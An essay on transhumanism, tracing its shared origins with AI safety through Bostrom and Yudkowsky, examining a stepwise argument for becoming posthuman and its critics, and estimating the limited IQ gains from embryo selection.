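# Becoming godlike by self-upgrading: the transhumanist hope and how it compares with AI safety

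## Where transhumanism and AI safety come from

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present human limits of lifespan, mind and body. Some transhumanists hope for a lifespan, an intelligence and a power over the world that no human has ever had. They think a person could reach these through a series of upgrades, each a deliberate technical change that raises some capacity. AI safety is research on how to stop artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and many who work in it worry that a machine will acquire such powers first and use them for the wrong ends. The hope and the worry have a common origin. In the 1990s the same people discussed both on the same email lists, and two who did much to found AI safety, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to it as transhumanists.

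### The basic terms

Bostrom calls a being posthuman if it has at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. The three capacities he considers are healthspan, cognition and emotion. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy and active in mind and body. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as an ear for music or a sense of humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. Someone with an ordinary mind who kept the health of a twenty-five-year-old for eight centuries would be posthuman, so the term includes beings who think much as we do as well as beings we could not understand.

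A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain that matters. A much-upgraded person could meet this definition, but most writers on AI safety mean a machine that was never a person.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. Writers use the word for both, though the two can differ, since a tyrant's AI might do exactly what the tyrant intends. Yudkowsky's older term was "Friendly AI". According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, an essay hostile to the field's larger ambitions, "aligned" replaced "Friendly" because it sounded less utopian and because, beyond the difficulty of specifying what is good, nobody knew how to get a superintelligent system to do anything reliably safe.

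An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Bostrom, a transhumanist, introduced the concept in 2002, and many AI safety researchers now work on the danger he defined. His original wording, which *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) repeats, reflects his transhumanism. It covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition refers to "intelligent life", a world in which posthuman descendants flourish and no old-style human remains need not count as a catastrophe. And because lost potential counts, a humanity that survived indefinitely at its present level might be a catastrophe if most of its potential lay in a posthuman future.

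"Godlike" is the least precise of these terms. In the modest sense, a godlike being has very great knowledge, power and lifespan, is in no way supernatural, and may or may not be good. The God of the philosophers combines knowledge, power and unending life with goodness, but a being that gained enough knowledge and power would not necessarily become good. Upgrading, if it works, raises capacities. Knowledge, power and lifespan are capacities or depend on them, while goodness is a matter of what a being does with its capacities. A woman who has lived ten thousand years and understands all of physics may still be vain or cruel, and she will be much harder to stop. The young Yudkowsky assumed that machines would become good as they gained knowledge and power, and AI safety began in large part when he gave up that assumption.

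### From Dante to the World Transhumanist Association

In the first canto of the *Paradiso*, Dante invents the verb *trasumanar*, "to pass beyond the human", to describe what happens to him as he rises towards heaven. He attributes this change to God. Nikolai Fedorov, the nineteenth-century philosopher behind Russian cosmism, instead believed that humanity's common task was to defeat death through science and then bring back everyone who had already died. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a twentieth-century palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, thought that evolution itself was heading towards a global consciousness, which he called the noosphere.

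The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized the term "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, though the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used it in 1940. Huxley wrote that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", where previously only scattered individuals had done so. The anthropologist Farman (2022) points out in *Transhumanism* that Huxley speculated about technology elsewhere, but in this essay he asked for "techniques of spiritual development" and opened with the universe becoming conscious of itself through a few human beings. Huxley was also a eugenicist, and some critics see the modern movement as eugenics under a new name. Transhumanists answer that they leave the choice to individuals and firmly condemn the coercive state programmes of the twentieth century.

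The technological ideas came from other writers. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1923 for taking control of human genetics, and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal speculated in 1929 about bionic implants. In the 1960s the physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed freezing people at death until medicine could repair them, a practice that became known as cryonics. Few people volunteered, but the idea attracted space enthusiasts, biologists and computer scientists, and Farman sees this group as the core from which the movement grew.

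That movement began in California in 1988, when Max More, a philosopher who had recently arrived from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. The word "extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition, and his principles included "boundless expansion" and "self-transformation". The early extropians leaned libertarian, though More later distanced himself somewhat from that tendency. He and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its most lasting product was probably its email list. Bostrom remembers the posts as very uneven in quality, but thinks the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print about future technologies.

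In early 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that universities could take seriously. One sentence of its founding Declaration, in the 2009 version, calls for urgent and heavy funding to reduce existential risks, extend life and relieve suffering. The Declaration also favours wide personal choice over memory drugs, life-extension therapies, cryonics and other ways of modifying oneself.

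Scholars disagree about what is central to transhumanism. Farman says its core is the belief that minds are fundamentally information, that machines can therefore be conscious, and that machine intelligence will eventually make biological humans obsolete. Bostrom says transhumanism doesn't depend on such radical prospects and would have plenty to work with in better drugs, gene therapy and anti-ageing medicine. Both descriptions fit real transhumanists, since some want to improve humans and others look forward to humans being replaced. This difference matters a good deal when arguing with them.

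### I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

Transhumanist hopes and AI safety worries both draw on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's quotation of this sentence omits the proviso. Transhumanists have found hope in the prospect of a last invention, while AI safety researchers have spent two decades on the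 problem of keeping such a machine under control.

The argument has a gap. Even if each machine can design a better one, there will be no explosion if the improvements shrink too fast. Suppose that, on whatever scale one likes, the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and each later improvement is half the previous one, so 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent. The machines would keep getting better, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. If each machine were instead 10 per cent better than the last, the growth would compound without limit. We can't tell from Good's definition which of these would happen. Bostrom reports that transhumanists have disagreed too, with some expecting a sudden transformation and others thinking AI will never bring one.

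Good's reasoning applies to human designers as well as machines. A person clever enough to improve human brains could start with her own and use the better brain to find the next improvement. This loop is one reason some transhumanists expect upgrades to lead so far.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the prospect to a wider audience under the name "singularity", a word John von Neumann had used in conversation decades before. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge expected humans to have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards.

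### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he borrowed Vinge's story *True Names* from the library. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls that when he reached a sentence about history's coming singularity, he thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Within months he was writing about it. On 18 November 1996, he announced two web pages in a message to the extropian list, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. One offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The other was a practical guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day. It included a warning that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The reasoning behind such a warning is that if an easy change had been all gain, evolution would probably have made it already.

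So a single message recommended both upgrading people and racing towards minds beyond the human, without suggesting that the two might conflict. The two goals still appeared together three years later in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote there that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors", and listed means ranging from "neurohacking" and brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both) to artificial intelligence.

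Yudkowsky saw no conflict because he believed that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality". In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of a series of autobiographical essays, he explains that he drew this conclusion after noticing that his own ethics rested on his intelligence. If that were true, the question of whose values the machine should have would not arise, and every year of delay would be a waste.

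Yudkowsky took several years to give up this belief. In 1997 or 1998 he argued online with fellow enthusiasts who thought it would be easy to defend against weapons built by molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things atom by atom. He pointed out that diamond walls do not withstand a nuclear bomb, and during the argument he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. But he concluded from this that AI must be developed at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) admits that this conclusion was convenient, since he had already been planning to go at full speed.

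In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI says the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The institute's declared purpose from 2000 to 2006, which the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes from its tax filings, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Both descriptions fit Yudkowsky's views at the time. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he had begun to wonder whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, presumably would prefer that. This seemed a small flaw in an otherwise perfect theory, and to fix it Yudkowsky began working out how to write a morality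 into a machine. He then had to think about details he had been able to skip while he expected the machine to discover morality by itself.

Transhumanists discussed the problem on their mailing lists. In October 2000, Yudkowsky's *Re: 'friendly AI' research* described a disagreement with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who seemed to expect a Friendly AI to grow slowly within an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid ascent more likely, and argued that designers should prepare for one in any case. In June 2002, his *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002) criticized the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular forecaster of exponential progress. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the singularity and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". Goertzel thought this unfair. The dispute is an early sign of the split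 between transhumanism and AI safety, since wanting to influence the singularity implies thinking it might go badly.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates Yudkowsky's final turn to late 2002, though *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the essays by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts it in 2003. He looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realized that carrying them out would have killed everyone, including him. He had once had careful arguments for going ahead in ignorance, but now he thought the only safe rule would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He still believed in the power of intelligence, but he no longer trusted that greater intelligence would lead to a good outcome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "deep atheism" for the resulting mistrust of nature and of "bare intelligence", which he connects directly to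 Yudkowsky's fear of misaligned machines. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem.

Yudkowsky plainly tells the story of his own errors to teach a lesson, but his old posts survive and support his account on the main point. It is less clear whether his change of mind should make anyone more confident in his later view. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew out of an impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided him at every stage, both before and after the change. The post does not assert this outright, because the evidence that these beliefs drove his work was uncertain. The worry is still fair, and it means that the case for danger has to rest on its arguments.

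Bostrom was writing about existential risk within four years of founding the transhumanist association, and he later set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2005 he wrote that building a machine able to destroy the human race could count as "a crime against humanity" if done without thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features. This concern is consistent with transhumanism, because someone who thinks the future could contain lives far longer and better than ours has more to lose from extinction than someone who expects more of the same. That explains much of the overlap between the two groups. Not every AI safety researcher is a transhumanist, however, and Palladium claims that the field has played down its origins to attract colleagues who do not share the older assumptions.

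People who do share them disagree about five questions. Does the person who begins a long series of upgrades survive to the end, or does somebody else gradually take their place? Do the person's values survive, or might the final being care about things that would have appalled the original person? Can upgrades to human beings keep pace with AI? Should people now alive, many of whom will die without new medicine, accept the risks of haste? What happens to everyone who cannot or does not want to upgrade?

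## The argument for becoming posthuman step by step

In the series of upgrades that transhumanists imagine, one treatment stops a person's ageing, the next sharpens her memory, and a much later one gives her some faculty that nobody has yet had. At each point she only has to decide whether to take one more upgrade. The stepwise argument turns this picture into a reason for taking them all:

1. Engineers can build each upgrade, and it works together with the earlier ones.
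2. Each upgrade is good for the person by her own standards.
3. The person survives each upgrade.
4. The values by which she judges survive it too.

Therefore she has reason to take the whole series.

Premise 1 depends on the technology, premise 3 on what makes someone the same person over time, and premise 4 on whether the upgrades change what she cares about. Premise 2 depends on a question of value, namely whether a longer, cleverer or happier life would be better for the person living it and would keep getting better as the upgrades accumulated. Someone could reject premise 2 while being certain of the rest.

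### Bostrom's case for wanting more

The fullest defence of premise 2 is Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He leaves aside whether posthumans are feasible, what they would cost and how they would affect society. He argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are, so he has not shown that every series of upgrades is worth taking.

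Bostrom begins with a story in which the reader changes. At first your bad knee heals, you can concentrate on difficult material, and you get more out of Proust than out of gossip magazines. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play the saxophone and work on your first novel. These changes are all within the natural human range, and Bostrom thinks your life has improved by any reasonable criteria. By your 170th birthday, you speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have. You and your friends play a game that is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years. He admits that our ability to imagine such a life fades beyond this point.

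Bostrom also gives an argument for each of his three capacities. On healthspan, he trusts what people do over what they say. In a 2005 poll for ABC News and USA Today, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said that living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that the first question prompted people to express the approved attitude to death, while the second sounded like a practical choice. (The second question also describes healthy habits, which may have led people to picture a healthier old age.) Old people's answers are better evidence. Bostrom cites Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), who asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining time they would give up in return for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up none,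 and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. A healthy woman of 90 who wants another year, and expects to want one again at 91, is already following the stepwise argument, and it is hard to name the age at which she should stop.

Bostrom argues that gains in cognitive ability don't seem to become less valuable as ability rises. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but gifted musicians seem at least as eager to become more musical as people with a poor ear. Money and fame explain some of this eagerness, so Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, instruments and paints. He guesses that the most talented would still work at least as hard on their talents as the others. If every gain is worth having up to the top of the present human range, it would be strange if gains suddenly became worthless just above it. Bostrom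 acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal and that talented people may have become talented because they wanted it more in the first place, in which case their eagerness is weak evidence for his view. Still, a modest version of the conclusion seems right. There is no particular reason for gains to stop being valuable at the limit of present human ability, though they might stop somewhere higher up.

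He has less evidence about emotion. A child cannot understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and perhaps we are in the same position with feelings that no human brain can yet produce.

Bostrom also argues that because a being with posthuman capacities could live in far more ways than a human can, it would be odd if all the best ways of living were already open to us. He compares us to a tribe in a narrow valley who hear from a sage on the ridge that the land stretches to the horizon, with lakes, forests and a sea. This is a fair reason to expect great goods among the new ways of living, but an equally fair reason to expect great evils, since a much larger set of lives probably includes some worse than any human has endured. Having more possible lives benefits us only if we can choose among them.

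### Freedom to choose and growth at a bearable pace

Transhumanists want the choice to belong to the person who will undergo the change. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), Max More may have coined the term "morphological freedom" in 1993, for the ability to alter one's body at will through surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology or uploading (running a detailed model of one's brain on a computer). In *Morphological Freedom*, a chapter that began as a talk in 2001, the Swedish transhumanist Sandberg (2013) treats this ability as a right that extends the right to one's own body. A critical article in The New Atlantis quotes him as holding that it is never acceptable to overrule this right. The critic thinks this takes modern liberalism to its logical extreme.

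A right to an upgrade does not make the upgrade good for you. It does add the option of stopping to the stepwise argument, because it covers refusal as well as change. A person who has taken nine upgrades may decline the tenth if it no longer looks good to her.

The chance to stop is one reason to prefer gradual upgrades to a single transformation. Someone who changes gradually can try each upgrade and stop if it doesn't suit her, without committing in advance to becoming a being she knows little about. Going slowly may also help her to survive as the same person. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if the changes come gradually, add to her old capacities without removing any, and each follow from her free and competent choice. He thinks it also helps if she keeps her memories, many of her desires and many of her friends, and if the transformation fits the story she tells about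 her life. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), written as a letter from the reader's possible future self, compares the change to a seed becoming a flower. The future self calls it growing up, and asks first for a longer life, because eighty years is hardly enough to get started.

Yudkowsky has a different reason for going slowly. He thinks growth is a large part of what would make a very long life worth living, a subject he calls fun theory. According to LessWrong's *Fun theory*, the aim is to preserve people's curiosity and love of learning while sparing them the extreme boredom of minds that have exhausted every challenge. A child can enjoy noughts and crosses for weeks, until she realizes that careful play always ends in a draw. Greater intelligence spoils that game for her but also lets her play chess. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky (2009) therefore wants people to get smarter fast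 enough to keep up with their accumulated experience, but not so fast that they cannot make the new intelligence their own. He also advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to it for a while, since the pleasure of good news fades. By that standard, jumping straight to the highest level would be a poor use of a long life, because it would leave no room for growth.

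Small improvements can add up to a very large change. Suppose we could measure mental capacity on a single scale and a person's capacity rose by 1 per cent a year. She would hardly notice the difference from year to year, yet after seven hundred years she would have more than a thousand times her original capacity. If she lived only fifty more years, she would gain about 64 per cent. Gradualists who want to change this much therefore need longer lives first.

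### What people hope to become

The word "posthuman" covers very different hopes, and premise 2 is easier to believe of some than of others. People who want only longer life and health want more of something they already have. Bostrom asks us to imagine what Beethoven or Goethe might have become with a few more vigorous decades, though he concedes that they might have turned into rigid old grumps who talked only about their youth. Greater intelligence is a less familiar good. It would probably change what a person finds worth doing, so she cannot judge it just by asking whether she would like more of her present life.

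In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto from 1995, David Pearce proposed to abolish suffering throughout the living world by redesigning nervous systems. People would always be happy, but to varying degrees, which he calls gradients of bliss. A dip would still alert them that something was wrong, but even the dips would be delightful. An obvious worry is that blissful people would stop responding to the world, as manic patients sometimes do. Bostrom grants that humans as now built may have a limit to how happy they can be before this happens, but he thinks differently built minds might use gradients of pleasure much as we use the whole range from pain to pleasure. If he is right, the worry counts against turning up pleasure in an unmodified brain, whereas Pearce proposes to modify the brain.

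Others hope for minds on a cosmic scale. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) looks forward to a time when intelligence descended from ours spreads through the matter of the universe and the universe "wakes up". It is hard to say whether becoming such a mind would be good for a person by her own standards, because almost nobody has standards for judging that kind of existence. A defender of the stepwise argument could reply that the person would acquire suitable standards along the way, but then her present standards would no longer support the last steps.

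In the religious version, God intends humans to become gods. Mormons have long taught that people can come to resemble God. Lorenzo Snow, a nineteenth-century president of their church, put it in a couplet: "As man now is, God once was; as God now is, man may be." The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, affirms that scientific knowledge and technological power are among the means God has ordained for this exaltation, including immortality, resurrection and the creation of new worlds. For its members, becoming godlike includes becoming good, because the God they hope to resemble is good. This gives them a stricter test of success than other transhumanists have. Someone who gained unlimited power but remained cruel would fail it, even though she would be godlike in the modest sense.

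### The reversal test

Many people have no specific objection to these upgrades but feel that humans are fine as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to tell whether this feeling rests on a reason or on status quo bias.

Their example is intelligence. Suppose that doctors had a safe and affordable way to raise everyone's intelligence, and that an opponent thought the result would be bad, perhaps because cleverer people would be more restless or invent worse weapons. The test is to ask her whether it would be better to lower everyone's intelligence by a similar amount, for example by putting a little lead back into petrol. If she says yes, her view is consistent, though few will share it. If she says no, she must believe that any change from the current level, up or down, would make things worse. Only a few points on a wide range can be like that, so she should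 explain why we are at one of them. LessWrong's *Reversal Test* applies the same reasoning to lifespan. Someone who thinks longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the present length is about right.

An opponent of raising intelligence might argue that evolution has already found the best level, but evolution selected for reproduction among our ancestors, which is not the same as a good life now. She might instead say that the present level is nothing special but that moving away from it would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord answer this second objection with another story. A poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain, and doctors respond with a permanent therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for the loss. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and unless someone intervenes, people will slowly become cleverer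 than they ever were. Most people would say we shouldn't damage our brains to prevent that. In this story, keeping the old level requires an intervention and reaching the higher one doesn't, so someone who opposed raising intelligence only because she disliked change should now accept the higher level.

Bostrom and Ord do not claim that preferring the status quo is always a mistake. The test is good at exposing prejudice, but it's a poor guide to how far anyone should go, because it only concerns a change from where we are now. If there is a best level of intelligence for beings like us, people who kept upgrading would eventually reach it, and they would then be right to want neither more nor less. The test therefore supports premise 2 for the early upgrades but leaves it open for the later ones.

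### Gifts, deaths and human pleasures

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) opens by describing the opponents of transhumanism as "bioconservatives", who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. The more interesting critics disagree with one another about what would go wrong.

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the wish for enhancement itself. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), he argued that enhancement expresses a drive to mastery and a failure to appreciate that our powers are gifts. He thinks that people who regard their talents as luck are readier to share the proceeds with the less lucky, and that people who had chosen their talents would lose that humility. Bostrom replies that he is asking whether a posthuman life would be good, not what wanting one reveals about a person. The reply is fair as far as it goes, because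 a man who takes up running out of vanity still gets fitter. It doesn't answer Sandel's point about sharing, but that point is doubtful for a different reason. Someone whose intelligence came from a public clinic would owe it to researchers, nurses and taxpayers, and she would have at least as much cause for gratitude as someone who inherited hers.

In Catholic teaching, the gift comes from God. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence, counts intelligence as an essential aspect of how God created humans in his image. *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (Inside the Vatican, 2025) reproduces a passage in which the note quotes the Book of Wisdom: "no man can form a god which is like himself". The passage warns against overvaluing machines, but believers could easily extend it to upgraded people. Two texts from 2026 discuss transhumanism by name. The Vatican's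 *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026) describes personal identity as both "a gift and a task", and says people shape it starting from the body they have been given. Leo XIV (2026) opens his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. He treats transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie the promises of AI, and contrasts them with an authentic "more than human" that comes through grace.

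Bostrom observed that many religious people look forward to an extremely radical transformation after death and expect it to be very good for them. They accept the goal of transformation but disagree with him about who can bring it about, as Dante would have disagreed with Fedorov. Christian transhumanists deny that people have to choose between grace and technology. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, Christian Transhumanism's response to Leo's encyclical, draws from it the question of what the new technologies will do "to uplift the least among us".

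Premise 2 refers to a person's own standards, so it may be false for a devout Catholic who thinks that accepting her given nature is part of loving God. Bostrom allows for such cases. He gives the example of Mr Bloggs, who is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. An upgrade might then be bad for him even if it made him healthier and wiser. Bostrom answers that most of us are not in this position. That is probably true, but one would have to ask people to find out how many are.

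Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, defended mortality in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001). He argued that we take life seriously, love beautiful things and act nobly partly because our time is short. He asked whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing a quarter more games, and noted that Homer's immortal gods lead shallow and rather frivolous lives. This is a good objection to living for ever, but transhumanist medicine offers less than that. If people stopped ageing but still had a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying each year, they would live a thousand years on average, and any of them could die on any day. Courage would not disappear, since people who risked their lives would be risking centuries. Nobody would have to use all of a greatly extended healthspan, and those who did could change what they do, as a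 tennis player might retire and become a botanist.

Kass and others also complain that a capacity someone gets from a pill is worth less than one she earns. Bostrom responds that the value of only some goods depends on how we get them. An Olympic medal is worth little if the winner cheated, but health is good however we get it, and he thinks posthuman capacities are more like health. That seems right about memory but less clearly right about patience, which we admire partly because it takes practice.

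The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar comes closest to refuting premise 2. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, meaning changes that take people far beyond present human limits. He argues that much of what we value depends on having roughly human abilities. A spectator can enjoy a marathon because she has some idea of what it is like to run until it hurts. The race would mean little to a being who could cover the distance in a few minutes without effort, and her friendships with ordinary people and most novels might come to mean little to her too. So each gain in a capacity may make it more useful while reducing how much it contributes to a life worth living.

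Bostrom answers this sort of worry by saying that someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song, and that posthumans could create new art to replace whatever they had outgrown. Agar can accept all of that and still object that the replacements would be good by the standards the person would have afterwards, which may not give her a reason to want them now. He illustrates the point with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless copies. The copies are content with the change, but their contentment gives nobody a reason to welcome it.

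Bostrom could point to childhood. Growing up changes our standards and makes us lose interest in much that we loved, yet we do not think it bad for a child to grow up. He says that if people normally went on to develop posthuman capacities, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. The comparison shows that a change of standards need not be a loss. But billions of adults can tell us what adulthood is like, and we have no such testimony about being posthuman. We also have some reason to give less weight to a four-year-old's standards than to a thoughtful adult's. Agar's objection therefore doesn't count against the first upgrades, but it makes the later ones a gamble. He would have difficulty saying where the first upgrades end, because any boundary between moderate and radical enhancement will be vague, and someone who takes small enough steps will never take one that plainly crosses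 it.

### Why a series of good steps can end badly

Suppose the objections all fail, and a person correctly judges each upgrade to be good for her when she takes it. Does it follow that the whole series is good for her?

Suppose each upgrade makes a person's life better by her own standards. Her life after the last upgrade must then be better than it was at the start, if those standards stay fixed and "better than" is transitive, so that whenever C is better than B and B is better than A, C is better than A. In symbols, if V(n) is the value of her life after n upgrades, then V(0) < V(1) < … < V(n), so V(0) < V(n). Someone who wants to resist the argument has to show that one of these conditions fails.

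The condition most likely to fail is that a person's standards stay fixed. Suppose a woman cares about only two things, closeness to her friends and understanding of the world, and has 10 points of each. At the start she weights friendship at 0.7 and understanding at 0.3, so her life scores 10. She then goes through three upgrades. Each one weakens her friendships somewhat and improves her understanding, and after each she cares a little more about understanding.

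| Upgrade | Friendship | Understanding | Her weights when she chooses | Gain by those weights | Gain by her first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | +3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Second | −3 | +4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Third | −6 | +4 | 0.3 and 0.7 | +1.0 | −3.0 |

Every upgrade looks good when she takes it, and each looks better than the one before. She ends with 21 points of understanding and no friendship. By the standards she began with, her life has fallen from 10 to 6.3, and she would have refused all three upgrades if someone had offered them together on the first day. Because she took them one at a time, she never had to compare the final state with the one she started in. This is a disadvantage of gradual change to weigh against its advantages.

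Something like this happens early in Bostrom's own story. You stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and find new friends with whom you can discuss things that "now seem" to you more significant. They may be more significant, but the person in the pub did not think so, and he might have been sorry to learn that improving his concentration would mean losing his friends.

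Premise 4 is supposed to rule this out, because it requires her values to survive. But premises 2 and 4 are in tension. Much of what Bostrom promises is new tastes, new feelings and new ideas of what matters. The more an upgrade's worth depends on these, the less likely it is to leave her standards unchanged. Longer life and better health are unlikely to change her values much, which is another reason the argument is strongest for them.

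A series can also end badly while the person's standards stay the same. Warren Quinn (1990) described a man who wears a device that passes a tiny electric current through him. Once a week he may turn it up one notch, permanently, in return for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week it seems sensible to take the money. After a thousand weeks he is rich and in agony, and would gladly give back the whole fortune to return to where he began, though his dislike of pain has never changed. If a difference he can't feel can still make his life worse, his judgement was mistaken. Otherwise, transitivity fails. A series of upgrades could work in the same way if each one brought an obvious gain in intelligence and an unnoticeably small loss of warmth.

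Quinn himself advised choosing a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keeping to it. Similarly, a person beginning a series of upgrades could write down what she would never want to lose, and have someone who knew her at the start compare her from time to time with the original. This would guard against both kinds of failure, but it would also rule out any later change that didn't meet her original standards. If she had been held to her standards at age seven, she might have ruled out coffee, opera and most of what she now enjoys.

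## The technical routes and how far each has got

Premise 1 of the stepwise argument is that engineers can build each upgrade and that each one works with those a person already has. People who hope for much greater intelligence mostly look to choosing or editing genes, to brain implants, or to running a copy of a brain on a computer. Clinics already sell a weak form of embryo selection, and surgeons have given dozens of paralysed volunteers implants that read their brain signals. But nobody has fully emulated any animal's brain, and no trial of any of these routes has made a healthy adult cleverer.

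### Embryo selection

Couples using in vitro fertilization (IVF) often end up with several embryos and have to decide which to implant first. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. Parents who select for intelligence choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

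The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly

gain = i(n) × s

Here n is the number of embryos, and s is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos, in IQ points. The multiplier i(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, took s to be 7.5 points, so the best of ten embryos should be about 11.5 points above the average.

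That figure assumes an ideal predictor. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. Siblings resemble each other, so only about half of the genetic variance that a score can capture by adding up effects appears among one couple's embryos. If those effects account for half of the population variance in IQ, a perfect score would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points among the embryos. For a real score, which explains a smaller fraction R² of the population variance, s is at most about 15 × √(R²/2).

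Lee, Wedow and colleagues (2018), in *Gene Discovery and Polygenic Prediction*, built scores from the DNA and schooling of 1.1 million people. In separate samples, the scores explained between 7 and 10 per cent of the variance in cognitive performance. At 10 per cent, s falls to about 3.35 points and the gain from ten embryos to about 5.2. Companies that sell embryo scores claim better predictors, but outsiders have had little chance to check them. Even doubling the variance explained would raise the gain only to about 7.3 points, because the gain grows with the square root of R².

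| Embryos | i(n) | Gain with an ideal score | Gain with a score that explains 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 10.9 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so in the general population a score partly reflects the effect of being brought up by well-educated people. That effect wouldn't help distinguish between embryos from one couple, who would all grow up in the same home. Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) compared twins with each other and with strangers, and found that scores for cognitive traits predicted differences between families about 60 per cent more strongly than differences within them. A correction of that size would reduce the five points to about three. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of about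 2.5 points using the scores available then, with a wide margin of error for any particular child. They also looked at large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

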